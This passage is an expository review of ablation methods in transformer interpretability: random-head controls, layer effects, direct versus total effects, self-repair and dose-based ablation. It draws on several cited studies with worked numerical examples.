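Even a very large effect from ablating selected heads is weak evidence if ablating random heads does nearly as much damage, and a much smaller effect can be better evidence if ablating random heads does almost nothing. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, found both situations with the same procedure in three language models that use about a billion parameters per token. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers trained on different collections of text. OLMoE 1B-7B has 7 billion parameters but uses only some of them for each token.

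Xu tested models on four tasks. In the indirect-object task, the models completed sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the park, John gave a book to" with the other name. In the greater-than task, they completed "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a number above 45. In the successor task, they supplied the next item in a sequence of days, months or numbers. In the variable-binding task, they read which cities two people live in and then named one person's city.

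Xu selected five heads at a time by their attention patterns. For the successor task, Xu chose the heads that attend most strongly from the last word to itself. For the indirect-object task, Xu made one selection of name-mover heads, which attend to the name the model should produce, and another of S-Inhibition heads, which attend to the repeated name. Xu replaced each head's output with its mean and recorded the change in accuracy. For every task except variable binding, Xu then did the same with ten random sets of five unselected heads from the same layers.

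The table shows the changes, in percentage points, for two of the tasks. The last column gives the extra damage from ablating the selected set, in standard deviations (SD) of the random sets. It is negative where ablating random heads did more damage.

| Task and selected heads | Model | Selected set | Random sets, mean ± SD | Extra damage in SDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, S-Inhibition | Pythia | −33 | −4.4 ± 7.3 | 3.9 |
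| Indirect object, name-mover | OLMoE | −18 | −0.5 ± 5.1 | 3.4 |
| Indirect object, S-Inhibition | OLMo | −32 | −6.6 ± 9.3 | 2.7 |
| Successor | OLMo | −81 | −57.5 ± 18.1 | 1.3 |
| Indirect object, name-mover | OLMo | −17 | −9.6 ± 8.8 | 0.8 |
| Successor | Pythia | −38 | −21.0 ± 29.5 | 0.6 |
| Successor | OLMoE | −2 | −21.3 ± 31.7 | −0.6 |
| Indirect object, S-Inhibition | OLMoE | +1 | −10.6 ± 13.5 | −0.9 |
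| Indirect object, name-mover | Pythia | +7 | +2.7 ± 4.0 | −1.1 |

Ablating OLMo's successor heads causes the largest drop in the table, 81 points, but this is only 1.3 standard deviations beyond the average for random sets. Ablating OLMoE's name-mover heads causes a drop of 18 points, which is 3.4 standard deviations beyond its random average. The two drops exceed their random averages by similar amounts, about 23 and 17.5 points, but the results for random sets vary more in OLMo.

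These distances are rough because each standard deviation comes from ten draws, and a p-value obtained by counting could not fall below 1/11, or 0.09, in any row. Ablating OLMo's successor heads reduced accuracy from 80.5 per cent to zero, so the contrast could not have been larger given how much damage the controls did. On the greater-than task, ablating random sets left accuracy almost unchanged in all three models, so the 69 points that Pythia lost without its selected heads clearly exceed the background damage.

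### Layer position

All five of OLMo's successor heads are in layer 0, so the control heads were chosen from that layer too. Xu attributes the large and variable control effects to first-layer heads doing processing that everything later depends on. Removing a random set that includes a critical head ruins the model's answers, while removing a set without one may have little effect. Suppose that removing one particular head lowers the score by 60 points and removing any other has no effect. If three random sets in ten contain that head, the average drop is 18 points and the standard deviation is 27, larger than the average.

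Experiments on other architectures also show how much position matters. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) examines models that combine attention with less compute-intensive ways of passing information along a text. One of them, Falcon-H1-0.5B, has 36 blocks, each with an attention component and a state-space component, which carries a running summary from word to word. Removing the state-space components from the first third of the blocks lowered the score on MMLU, a four-option knowledge test, from 56.8 to 25.5 per cent, about what guessing would give. Removing the same number from the last third lowered it only to 53.8 per cent. When attention components were removed instead, the score was 27.8 per cent for the first third and 55.3 per cent for the last.

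In Qwen3.5-0.8B, another of the models studied, the first layer adds a vector about twice as long as its input. The other layers add vectors about half as long as their input, on average. Skipping the first layer therefore gives all later layers an input very unlike the one they normally get.

In Pythia's successor task, the effect of removing the ten random sets of heads ranged from a gain of 1 point in accuracy to a loss of 73, so at least one set lowered accuracy nearly twice as much as the selected set did. Layer 0 cannot explain this wide spread, although Xu attributes it to that layer, because the selected heads are in layers 1, 2, 3, 7 and 8 and the random heads came from the same layers. A more likely cause is that these layers contain other heads important for the task. Pythia has a group of heads in layers 1 to 7 that attend to the previous word, and removing that group lowered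 successor accuracy by 28 points. A random set could easily include some of them.

Xu concludes that controls from the same layer vary too much to test selections concentrated in layer 0, and relies more on the previous-token heads in those cases. That is reasonable, but it isn't a reason to draw the controls from the whole network instead. With whole-network controls, OLMo's successor heads would probably look highly specific just because they are in layer 0.

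Components selected from early layers can still stand out from their neighbours, as Huang's copying heads did in GPT-2 small. But Huang removed heads one at a time and averaged the effects, so no control lost several important heads together, which made the control distribution narrower.

### Controls that improve performance

Removing the name-mover heads from Pythia raised its accuracy on the indirect-object task by 7 points. Removing random sets of heads matched to them also raised accuracy, by 2.7 points on average. The 7-point gain is about one standard deviation above that average, so it is weak evidence that the name-mover heads interfere with the right answer. Without the random control, the gain might have suggested that they do.

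When removing the control set improves performance, the contrast between the two removals is larger than the effect of removing the selected set. In OLMo's variable-binding task, removing the selected heads lowered performance by 26.6 points and removing the control heads raised it by 6.0, for a contrast of 32.6 points. The control value comes from only one random set of heads.

Xu's other results show that a single random control set can be unreliable. Ablating the first random set for OLMo's S-Inhibition heads raised accuracy by 5 points, and Xu described the ratio between the selected and control effects as infinite. Over ten sets, the average was a loss of 6.6 points, which reduces the difference between the two effects from 37 to about 25 points and the ratio to 4.8. Xu's final classification still gives the ratio as infinite. For Pythia's successor heads, ablating the first random set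 lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, so the selected set seemed to do eleven times as much damage, but with ten sets the ratio was 1.8.

### Indispensable components and too few draws

A few components whose removal severely damages the model can dominate the average of a small number of random draws. Qwen3.5-0.8B has 24 layers, of which 6 use ordinary attention and 18 use linear attention, a form that needs less computation. Borobia and colleagues removed a layer by passing its input directly to the next one. Removing the six ordinary attention layers raised perplexity from 7.6 to 625. Removing six random layers raised it to an average of 41,154 over five draws.

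On these figures, the attention layers seem far less important than six layers chosen blindly. Borobia and colleagues report the difference as a factor of 66, while advising caution because the random results vary so much. One of the five draws included layer 0 and gave a perplexity of 204,370. The other four averaged 350, and

(204,370 + 4 × 350) / 5 = 41,154.

Without that one draw, the comparison reverses, and removing the attention layers gives a perplexity 1.8 times as high as removing random ones.

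A random choice of 6 layers out of 24 includes layer 0 one time in four. The probability that all five draws miss it is 0.75⁵, or about 0.24, so roughly one in four repetitions of this experiment would probably have pointed to the opposite conclusion. The mean depends mostly on how many of the five draws include layer 0. If every such draw were equally damaging, the mean would be about 350 with none, 41,000 with one and 82,000 with two. With more draws, the mean would settle near 51,000, but hardly any individual draw would be close to that value.

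Averaging the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, would reduce the influence of the extreme draw. The random layers would then have an average loss of at most 7.1 nats, compared with 6.4 for the attention layers, and the factor of 66 would shrink to about 2. A fairer control would also leave layer 0 out of the random sets, because it uses linear attention and so could never have been in the selected set. This would compare the attention layers with layers that are not known in advance to be indispensable. The four draws without layer 0 suggest that the attention layers would then appear more important, but four draws are too few to be confident.

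Removing a random set can also do more damage than removing a selected set, because the random set contains important components that the selection misses. In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) gave 17 language models patterns to complete, such as AAABAAA, which continues with B. One group of attention heads, which they call novelty heads, attends to the symbol that stands out. In Llama-3.1-70B, removing 800 of these heads lowered accuracy from 71.5 to 63.5 per cent. Without a control, this 8-point drop would suggest that the heads make a modest contribution, but removing 800 random heads usually brought accuracy below 50 per cent.

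Another ablation helps to explain this. Pinier and colleagues removed 125 heads, chosen because their outputs raise the probability of the right answer, and accuracy fell below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. A random 800 of the model's 5,120 heads contains about 20 of those 125 on average, and the novelty heads may include fewer. The random heads matched the novelty heads only in number, so differences in layer may also contribute.

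Even with 20 random control sets, a single set can determine whether a result counts as significant. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) compared selected sets of 100 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes both images and text, with 20 control sets matched on layer and another 20 matched on both layer and attention to the image. One selected set scored higher than every control matched on both properties, but not higher than every control matched on layer alone, although extra matching would normally make a control harder to exceed. A single random draw can produce this disagreement, because a set that exceeds all 20 controls has p = 1/21, or 0.048, while a set that exceeds 19 of them has p = 2/21, or 0.095. For two of its comparisons, the study used 250 layer-matched sets, which lowers the smallest possible p-value to 0.004.

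### Activity and other measures of size

Differences in activity can inflate a contrast, as they did when Wilam's pooled score favoured strongly active neurons. Matching on activity or a similar property is less informative when the control has only a few components. *Borrowed Geometry* (Bektursun, 2026) took one layer of the language model Gemma 4 31B, kept its weights fixed, and trained a small network around it to control a simulated robot that moves cubes. The selected attention head, head 28 of the layer's 32, attends to matching words in English text. Zeroing it lowered the robot's success rate over 30 attempts by 53.3 points, from 63.3 to 10.0 per cent. Zeroing head 5, which scores low on the same attention measure, lowered it by 16.7 points, to 46.7 per cent. The first drop was 3.2 times the second.

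Bektursun then zeroed each head in the layer in turn. Three of the 32 heads did more damage than head 28, so a randomly chosen head has a 4/32 (0.125) chance of doing at least as much. Head 5, the control, ranked 23rd. The average drop was 25.9 points, so head 28 did about twice the damage of a typical head in its layer. The ratio of 3.2 is partly due to the control's effect being smaller than average. The top four heads differ by at most two attempts out of 30, which is too little to rank them reliably.

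Bektursun also retrained the system, for five training runs in all. Ablating head 28 did more damage than ablating head 5 in every run, but the ratio averaged 1.82, and 3.20 was the highest of the five. The replication is fairly good evidence that head 28 matters more than head 5. It does not show whether head 28 is special within the layer, because it compares only these two heads.

How much head 28 stood out depended on which property was used to match the controls. Ablating the three heads closest to it in the length of their output during the task lowered success by 18.9 points on average, and ablating head 28 lowered it 2.8 times as much. For the three heads closest in output matrix size, the average drop was 45.6 points and the ratio was 1.2. Bektursun concludes that matrix size partly predicts the damage. However, ablating two of those three heads did more damage than ablating head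 28, while ablating the third lowered success by only about 20 points. A regression over all 32 heads found no detectable relation between matrix size and damage (p = 0.75) once other properties were included. With only three control heads, the ratio of 1.2 could easily be due to chance.

Even size can be matched in several ways, and *Beyond Endpoint Gains* (2026) shows how much the choice can matter. The study compares a general language model with a version trained further for medicine, and applies or reverts parts of the difference between their weights instead of ablating activations. In one pair of models, applying only the changes to the MLP weights reproduced 70 per cent of the medical improvement. To test whether this effect was specific to the MLPs, the study applied random groups of weight changes, matched in three ways, with ten draws each. In the table, 1 stands for the whole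 improvement, and energy means the sum of the squared weight changes.

| Weight changes applied | Gemma 3 to MedGemma | Qwen2.5 to HuatuoGPT-o1 |
|---|---|---|
| All MLP changes | 0.699 | 1.024 |
| Random, same number of matrices | 0.437 | 0.680 |
| Random, same energy | 0.563 | 1.098 |
| Random, same number of parameters | 0.814 | 1.115 |

In both pairs, the MLP changes do better than random groups with the same number of matrices and worse than random groups with the same number of parameters, because MLP matrices are large. In the Gemma pair, they hold 83 per cent of the parameters in 43 per cent of the matrices, so a random group with as many matrices usually carries much less of the update. A random group with as many parameters must include at least 80 per cent of the MLP parameters, because the attention matrices together hold only 17 per cent of the total. Since this control consists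 mostly of MLP changes, its similar result is weak evidence against a special role for the MLPs, though it suggests that the attention changes contribute something.

Reverting the MLP changes in the medical version of Gemma left 36 per cent of the improvement, while reverting the attention changes left 70 per cent. The study did not revert random groups for comparison in this direction. The MLPs have five times as many parameters as attention, so the larger drop could simply reflect the larger number of parameters reverted.

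### Functions spread over many components

A researcher whose selected heads do no more damage than the controls can object that the control was too strict. If many heads share a function, the control sets will contain heads that do the same work. Suppose that each participating head contributes an amount c and that contributions simply add up. Removing five selected heads costs 5c. If a fraction q of the other heads in those layers also take part, five random ones cost 5qc on average, and

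contrast = 5c − 5qc = 5(1 − q)c.

The contrast falls to zero when every head takes part, even though the selected heads contribute as much as before.

When heads share functions, removing either the selected heads or the control heads can also have little effect, because the remaining heads compensate. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) looked for heads that help Pythia models tell apart the meanings of ambiguous words. In the 14-million-parameter model, removing the selected heads did measurably more harm than removing baseline heads. In the 410-million-parameter model, the difference was very small, and it was absent in the layer that distinguished the meanings best. The study suggests that the heads' functions overlap. Bektursun found a clearer sign of overlap in a memory task using six layers of Gemma, which have 192 heads in total. Zeroing four selected heads raised the error rate only from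 0.05 to 0.07, so the other 188 performed nearly as well without them. Keeping only those four gave an error rate of 0.48, close to the 0.50 expected from guessing.

The objection is therefore plausible in some networks, but accepting it means giving up the claim that the selected heads matter more than their neighbours. It also needs evidence beyond the lack of a difference between selected and random heads, because heads that merely support general processing would produce the same result. In OLMo's successor task, removing random heads in layer 0 may do so much damage because they all help to continue sequences, or because the model can't process its input properly without them. Removing the same random sets on unrelated tasks would help to separate these explanations, since the damage should be much smaller there if the heads share a function specific to sequences.

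Another test is to remove all the suspected components together. Xu did this for Pythia's indirect-object task. Removing the name-mover heads alone raised accuracy by 7 points, and removing the S-Inhibition heads alone lowered it by 33. Removing both lowered it by 53 points, so the name-mover heads seem to matter once the S-Inhibition heads are gone. Xu reports no results for removing random sets of ten heads, so some of the extra 20-point drop could be general damage. But removing random sets of five heads from the same layers as the S-Inhibition heads lowered accuracy by only 4.4 points on average, so general damage probably explains only part of the extra drop.

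## Contributions inside the network and effects at its output

Removing an attention head may barely change a model's answer even if the head strongly supports that answer, because later layers may compute something different once the head is gone. This could be why removing Pythia's name-mover heads did harm only when the S-Inhibition heads were missing too. Researchers can check by measuring a head's contribution both in the residual stream, where the head writes its output, and at the logits, after the rest of the network has run without it. The two measurements often differ, and researchers dispute what the difference means.

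### The direct effect

The residual stream after the last layer, r, is a sum of component outputs c_1, c_2 and so on. Each logit would also be a sum, with one term per component, if the step from r to the logits were linear, but the final normalisation makes it nonlinear. In GPT-2 this normalisation is LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation σ, and applies a fixed rescaling and shift. Researchers can fold everything except the division into the unembedding matrix. The division is harder to handle because σ depends on every component's output.

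The usual solution is to record σ in the intact model and treat it as a constant. If u_t is the unembedding vector of token t and b_t a fixed offset, the token's logit is then

logit_t = (u_t · r)/σ + b_t = Σ_j (u_t · c_j)/σ + b_t,

and the term for component j is its direct effect,

DE_j = (u_t · c_j)/σ.

Researchers call this calculation direct logit attribution. For the direct effect on a margin, they replace u_t with the unembedding vector of the correct answer minus that of the wrong answer. An ablation that replaces c_j with c̃_j removes a direct effect of u_t · (c_j − c̃_j)/σ. *The Hydra Effect* derives the same quantity from a causal definition, as the change in the logit when one component's output is changed and all the other components and σ are held at their intact values. Only what a component writes at the position of the prediction can have a direct effect, since information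 from other positions has to pass through an attention head first.

Holding σ fixed can introduce a large error. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) checked the approximation by subtracting each head's output from r and normalising the result again. Across the heads of GPT-2 small, the two calculations differed by 49 per cent of the average size of the exact effect, with a 95 per cent interval from 30 to 66. They also fine-tuned a version of the model in which σ is constant. Its error was zero, as the algebra requires, but its loss was about 0.07 nats higher than after ordinary fine-tuning. It is also a slightly different model from the one researchers usually want to explain.

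The 49 per cent gap depends partly on how one defines a head's direct effect. One can count a change in σ as part of that effect or as part of the network's response to losing the head. The formula for DE_j excludes any change in σ, so the change counts as part of the response.

### The total effect and self-repair

To measure the total effect, the researcher ablates the component, lets everything after it recompute, and subtracts the new logit from the old one. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give the example of a head that adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token. When they ablate it, the logit falls by only 0.2. So

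self-repair = direct effect removed − total effect = 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3.

Changes after the head have made up for 0.3 of the lost 0.5, assuming that the ablation removes the whole direct effect. That is roughly true if the replacement output comes from unrelated text, because such output is unlikely to favour the correct token.

The total effect can also exceed the direct one. If a head's direct effect is 0.5 but ablating it lowers the logit by 0.8, the other 0.3 comes from later components doing worse without it. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage and set it aside. It is clearest in early layers. In the model studied in *The Hydra Effect*, ablating these layers had large total effects although their direct effects were almost zero, as one would expect if later layers build on their output.

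| Direct effect removed | Total effect | Difference | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Later changes are absent or cancel out |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | Self-repair |
| 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.6 | Overcorrection: the ablation raises the logit |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.3 | Downstream breakage |
| 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 | The component acts only through later components or σ |
| −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.3 | Self-repair of a component that lowers the logit |

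A difference of −0.3 appears twice with opposite meanings, so readers need the sign of the direct effect to interpret it. The difference is also a net figure, so a self-repair of 0.3 could consist of 0.5 from components that compensate and −0.2 from others that fail without the head.

### Early evidence for self-repair

*The Hydra Effect* compared direct and total effects in every layer of a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. Its 1,209 prompts asked for facts, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. The study measured each layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer, then ablated the layer using outputs from 15 other prompts to measure its total effect. For most prompts and layers, ablation lowered the logit by less than the direct effect, even though it removes the direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers. The two measures were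 only weakly correlated.

To locate the compensation, the study ablated a layer and recalculated the direct effects of all later layers. In its examples, removing one attention layer increased the contribution of another attention layer soon after it. This pattern gives the Hydra effect its name, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when it lost one. Many late MLP layers, which lowered the logit of the top answer in the intact model, lowered it less after the ablation. The relative contributions of attention and MLP layers to the compensation varied with depth. When the study ablated attention layer 23 of 32, nearly all the compensation came from the MLPs, and a linear fit of compensation against the lost direct effect explained 92 per cent of the variance. In the middle layers, the attention and MLP changes together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit.

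The Chinchilla model shows self-repair even though it was trained without dropout, a training method that disables random parts of a network. Its self-repair must therefore have a cause other than dropout, which earlier researchers had suggested forces networks to acquire backups.

The study also used a toy model to show that two different mechanisms can produce the same ablation result. In the first, which the study calls erasure, a later component cancels part of an earlier component's contribution and stops when there is nothing left to cancel. In the second, a later component does nothing until the earlier one is missing and then takes over. The contributions to the logit, using the numbers from Rushing and Nanda's example, would be as follows:

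| Mechanism | Head | Later component before ablation | Later component after ablation | Sum before | Sum after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Backup | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The total effect is 0.2 in both rows, but it means something different in each. Under erasure, the head and its opponent together add 0.2 to the intact model's logit. Under backup, the head adds 0.5 to the intact model's logit, and ablating it causes a later component to make a contribution that is absent from the intact model. Distinguishing the two cases requires measuring the later component's contribution in the intact model.

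Rushing and Nanda extended the work from whole layers and factual prompts to single heads and ordinary text. They replaced each head's output in Pythia-1B with its output on unrelated text, across a million tokens, and repeated the experiment on other models. Many heads in later layers had smaller total effects than their direct effects implied. But the amount of self-repair for a single head varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes it exceeded the direct effect, so removing the head improved the prediction. For some heads with substantial direct effects, the direct effect on a token had no clear relation to the change after ablation. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation or follow simple rules.

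They identified two mechanisms, one of which needs no later head or neuron. Removing a head that points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the residual stream shortens the stream, so σ falls to a smaller value σ′ and all the remaining contributions grow. If D is the direct effect removed and no later head or MLP changes, then

total effect = (σ/σ′) D − (σ/σ′ − 1) logit.

Suppose that D is 0.5, the token's original logit is 12 and σ/σ′ is 1.02. The total effect is then 0.51 − 0.24 = 0.27, so a 2 per cent change in the normalisation offsets almost half of the direct effect.

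The replacement value affects this form of self-repair. Rushing and Nanda studied one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, on the 2 per cent of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The scale σ fell on 91 per cent of these tokens under resample ablation, 99 per cent under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation. Across models, they estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on such tokens. They treat the figure as a rough indication, and it may be too high because they capped each token's value between 0 and 100 per cent, which turned negative values into zeros. Elsewhere they describe the 30 per cent as a share of the self-repair, not of the direct effect.

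The other mechanism is erasure by individual neurons. These neurons usually reduced the correct token's logit in the intact model and reduced it less after the ablation. A few neurons often accounted for much of the compensation. On more than 40 per cent of the tokens examined in Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10 per cent of one head's direct effect. These neurons were picked after the fact, separately for each token, because they had changed the most, which inflates their apparent importance. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest compensators on more than 16 per cent of tokens.

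Rushing and Nanda also discuss a possible reason for true backups. If several heads can do the same task, the first to do it may leave a signal that the task is done. Removing that head would then leave the task for the next capable one. In support, they report that backup name movers start copying names when they receive the residual stream that the earlier name movers normally read.

### The strength of an ablation as a dose

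*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that self-repair does follow a simple rule. They say the compensating components already oppose the ablated one in the intact model, and that the ablation releases this opposition. An ordinary ablation compares only two states of the network, so it cannot show whether a component responds gradually or switches on. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the strength of the intervention.

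Ahmad and colleagues tested whether four models could classify statements as true or false. The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters and came from the Gemma, Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the attribute it asserted. The readout was the verdict margin, which is the average logit of the words for the right verdict minus the average logit of the words for the wrong one. In each model, one or two neurons, called the core, had a large effect on this margin.

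Let a(x) be a core neuron's activation on a statement x, and a(x′) its activation on the partner. Their midpoint and difference are

m = (a(x) + a(x′))/2 and Δ = a(x′) − a(x).

Setting the neuron to a value v then amounts to giving the dose

λ(v) = 2(m − v)/Δ.

The intact model has λ = 1. At λ = 0, the neuron's value is the midpoint between its values on the two statements in the pair, so it carries no information about which one the model is processing. At λ = −1, the neuron has the value it would have on the other statement, so its signal is reversed.

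Swapping the core to λ = −1 lowered the margin by 53 to 57 per cent, which the paper describes as the core's share of the total effect. But a swap removes the right signal and inserts the wrong one. If the margin changes in proportion to the change in λ, removing the right signal without inserting the wrong one would lower the margin by only about a quarter.

Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much a later direction r contributes to the verdict at each dose. A direction here is a fixed vector that a neuron or part of an attention head writes to the residual stream. The measurement places one intervention inside another:

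1. Set the core to dose λ on both statements. The two core activations then lie equally far from the midpoint, on opposite sides.
2. Record the verdict margin on x.
3. With the core still at this dose, replace r's activation on x with its activation on x′ in the same altered model.
4. Record the margin again. The fall from step 2 to step 4 is r's contribution, E_r(λ).

The core's own loss of signal lowers both margins equally, so it cancels in the subtraction. E_r is a total effect because everything after r can change in response to the replacement. Older studies of self-repair measured later components by direct logit attribution, which is less reliable for components further from the output. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that this is why those studies found compensating components only in late layers.

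Their proposed law is

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ.

The intercept own_r is r's contribution when the core carries no signal, and the slope γ_r is how strongly that contribution depends on the core's signal. As the core's signal weakens, r's contribution rises if γ_r is negative, which makes r a counterweight, and falls if γ_r is positive, which makes r a relay.

Suppose own_r = −0.5 and γ_r = −1. In the intact model, r contributes −0.5 − 1 = −1.5, so it opposes the verdict. Removing the core's signal raises this contribution to −0.5, and reversing the signal raises it to +0.5. A conventional ablation study would count the gain of 1 from removal as self-repair, even though own_r and γ_r do not change. One counterweight in Gemma contributed −2.1 in the intact model and as much as +3.9 at lower doses.

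The tests covered 81 directions downstream of a core. Ahmad and colleagues had chosen them from the weights alone, before any intervention, because they promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. For each direction, they fitted a line at λ = 1, 0 and −1, with a shared slope for true and false statements and a separate intercept for each. After correction for multiple tests, 68 of the 81 slopes differed reliably from zero, 52 of them negative and 16 positive. Of the other 13, seven were close to zero and six narrowly missed the threshold.

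A slope that differs from zero shows only that a direction's contribution changes with the core. To test whether the relationship is a straight line, Ahmad and colleagues ran two further doses, +½ and −½, and kept the fitted lines unchanged. The lines predicted these results with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model, and a median error of at most 9 per cent of each direction's range. (An R² of 1 would be perfect prediction, and 0 no better than guessing the average.) The separate intercepts matter, because with a common one the R² for Mistral was −0.41.

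Both test doses lie between doses used for fitting, so the results support a smooth response but don't rule out a gentle curve, as the paper acknowledges. The response levels off beyond full reversal, and the law covers only doses from −1 to 1. The fits also use averages over hundreds of statement pairs. If a component switched on abruptly, but at a different dose for each pair, the average could still rise in a nearly straight line. Excluding this possibility would require curves for individual pairs.

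Another result suggests that the opposition exists before any ablation. For each direction, Ahmad and colleagues compared the vector that the core writes with the weights through which the direction reads the residual stream. The more closely the two aligned, the steeper the slope tended to be, regardless of its sign (Spearman correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 across models). However, the alignment predicted a direction's effect in the intact model about as well as it predicted the slope, so it does not specifically measure the response to ablation.

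### Why zero and mean ablation give uneven doses

An ordinary ablation sets a neuron to the same value on every input, but the dose still varies because m and Δ differ from pair to pair. The dose is 2m/Δ for zero ablation and 2(m − ā)/Δ for mean ablation, where ā is the average activation over the reference set. For example, two pairs of statements might have an overall average activation of 2.5.

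| Pair | Activation on true statement | Activation on false statement | Dose of zero ablation on true statement | Dose of mean ablation on true statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | −1 | 0.25 |
| B | 3.5 | 2.5 | −6 | −1 |

Zero ablation exactly reverses the signal in pair A and overshoots by a factor of six in pair B. Mean ablation leaves a quarter of the signal in pair A and fully reverses it in pair B. On the false statements, each dose has the opposite sign. Zero ablation does nothing to the false statement in pair A because its activation is already zero, but it strengthens the signal sixfold in pair B. A small difference between the two activations makes the dose large because Δ is in the denominator. With resample ablation, the dose depends on which other input supplies the replacement.

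A later component's measured self-repair will therefore vary from prompt to prompt, even if the component responds by a fixed rule. This could explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda saw. How much is unknown, because the dose is defined only for pairs of matched inputs, and ordinary text does not come in such pairs.

### Standing opposition or backup

Ahmad and colleagues reject both the view that components switch on to replace a missing one and Rushing and Nanda's conclusion that self-repair is unlikely to have a single explanation. The positions still overlap, because erasure, which both older studies reported, is already a form of standing opposition. The dispute is over whether standing opposition also explains the remaining cases, including the heads that seemed to act as backups.

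Ahmad and colleagues tested those heads on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, where researchers first described backup behaviour. Seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. This is good evidence against a simple switch in those seven, but the other three did not fit. The main experiments cover one task, with the verdict read at a single position. The directions were also selected for recognisable vocabulary, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may not hold for other components. The relays' support weakens when the core's signal does, which adds to downstream breakage, so a network can contain both kinds of response at once.

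The two studies also differ on how much normalisation explains. In a check on 50 pairs per model, Ahmad and colleagues found that it explained at most 4.5 per cent of the change in later directions' contributions, while Rushing and Nanda's figure was 30 per cent. These figures need not conflict, because they are shares of different quantities and come from different interventions. Removing a head's output usually shortens the residual stream, but giving a neuron the value it has on a partner statement may not.

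### Components that act through normalisation

A component can affect the output by changing σ, even if its direct effect is almost zero. Suppose the normalisation divides a vector by its length. The residual stream is (3, 4), with length 5, and the unembedding vectors of two tokens are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Their logits are 0.6 and −0.6, so the first token has a probability of 77 per cent. Removing a component that contributed (0, 4), which had no direct effect on either token, leaves a stream of (3, 0), with length 3. The logits become 1 and −1, and the first token's probability rises to 88 per cent.

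Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found neurons that work this way. These "entropy neurons" sit in the last MLP layer and have unusually long output vectors. The vectors point almost entirely in directions that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero. GPT-2 small has about a dozen such directions out of 768. When an entropy neuron is active, it lengthens the residual stream, which increases σ and scales all the logits down. This makes the model less confident but rarely changes its top prediction.

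To measure how much of a neuron's effect passes through σ, Stolfo and colleagues replaced the neuron's activation with the mean on 25,600 tokens of web text and recorded the change in loss, once with σ recomputed and once with σ frozen. The two results differed substantially for six entropy neurons, and in some cases the effect with σ frozen was a small fraction of the full effect. The results did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons, so the difference is not typical of neurons in the last layer.

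Neurons that lower a model's confidence reduce its loss when it is wrong and increase it when it is right. These effects don't cancel here because the experiment averages the absolute change in loss. Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in models from several families, including ones as large as LLaMA2-7B. Direct logit attribution would have missed these neurons. Baroni and colleagues confirmed the mechanism by showing that GPT-2's entropy neurons are inactive in versions of the model where σ is constant.

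### Controls for internal measures

Direct effects are cheap to compute for every head at once, so researchers often use them to decide which heads to ablate. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, do this while keeping the two kinds of measurement apart. If s_i is head i's output projected onto the difference between two answers' unembedding vectors, they write the margin after ablating a set H as

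margin after = margin before − Σ_{i in H} s_i + ξ.

The residual ξ contains the self-repair and any error from ignoring the final normalisation. Their results linking s_i to the ablation effect hold only if ξ is small, and they state that nothing about the residual stream guarantees that it is.

Li and colleagues gave Pythia-410M prompts with either 50 or 150 Bs among 200 symbols and measured how the count changed the model's preference between two unrelated words. They selected the half of the 384 heads with the largest direct contributions to this change and tested them by ablation. When the Bs came first, zeroing one head removed 91 per cent of the count's effect, compared with an average of 2 per cent for random heads from the same layer. The ablation and its control therefore support the claim about this head without relying on ξ. The selection could still miss heads that act only through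 later layers, since their s_i may be small.

Tests of whether one component acts through another need controls too. Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, examined AION-1, a transformer that can estimate a galaxy's redshift, the stretching of its light that indicates how far away it is. Zeroing Head 3 in the first of the model's 12 blocks lowered R² by 0.052, from 0.931, while zeroing any other head in that block lowered it by no more than 0.003. To find out whether Head 3's effect passes mainly through a few later heads, Zhang and colleagues screened all the heads in the model and found four plausible mediators in later blocks.

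Their first test removed Head 3's output from the input of one later head at a time and left everything else intact. Removing it from one of the four candidate heads caused at most 7.1 per cent of the damage caused by zeroing Head 3, and removing it from a control head caused at most 0.16 per cent. The changes inside the network looked much larger, with the difference between a head's new and old outputs being 79 to 105 per cent as large as the old output for candidates and 49 to 79 per cent for control heads. The later heads clearly depend on Head 3, but a large change in their outputs does not reliably indicate a large change in the prediction.

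The second test zeroed Head 3 while holding all four candidates at their normal outputs, so that its loss could not spread through them. The mediated fraction is

M = 1 − (damage with the later heads frozen)/(damage without freezing).

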